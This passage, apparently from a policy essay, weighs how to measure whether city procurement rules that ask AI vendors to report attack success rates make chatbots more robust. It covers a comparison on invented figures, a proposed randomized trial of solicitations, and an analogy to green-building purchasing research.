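| Integrators that sell to other buyers | 28% | 20% | −8 points |

In this invented example, attack success rates fell in both groups, perhaps because the underlying models improved or a well-known incident frightened the industry. These causes should affect both groups about equally. The extra 10-point fall among the cities' suppliers would therefore be the best estimate of the rule's effect, if the two groups had been improving at the same pace before the rule and no other law applied only to city suppliers.

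The comparison would miss part of the effect if the cities persuaded a developer such as OpenAI to harden a model that both groups use. Shops and restaurants would then benefit too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking separately at protections that integrators control, such as filters and permissions. They could also check whether developers improved the protections the cities requested more than other protections.

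Random assignment would be even more convincing. The GovAI Coalition could ask volunteer members to randomly choose which of their solicitations include a scored question about attacks. If the question raised the share of winning vendors that supplied an attack success rate for the city's configuration from 20 to 40 percent, a trial with about 80 solicitations in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. It would take longer to learn whether the systems themselves became more robust.

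There appears to be no causal study of this kind on procurement standards and software security. The change in federal red-teaming rules can't supply the missing evidence, because OMB dropped its requirement so soon.

Research on buildings suggests that purchasing can change what suppliers do. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities weren't bound by the rule, but they adopted LEED more often than developers in similar cities, and more local building professionals trained in it. A demanding AI buyer might help other buyers in the same way. But those cities could name an existing standard and have an assessor check buildings against it, while a city that wants a robust chatbot would first have to decide which attacks the chatbot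 must resist.
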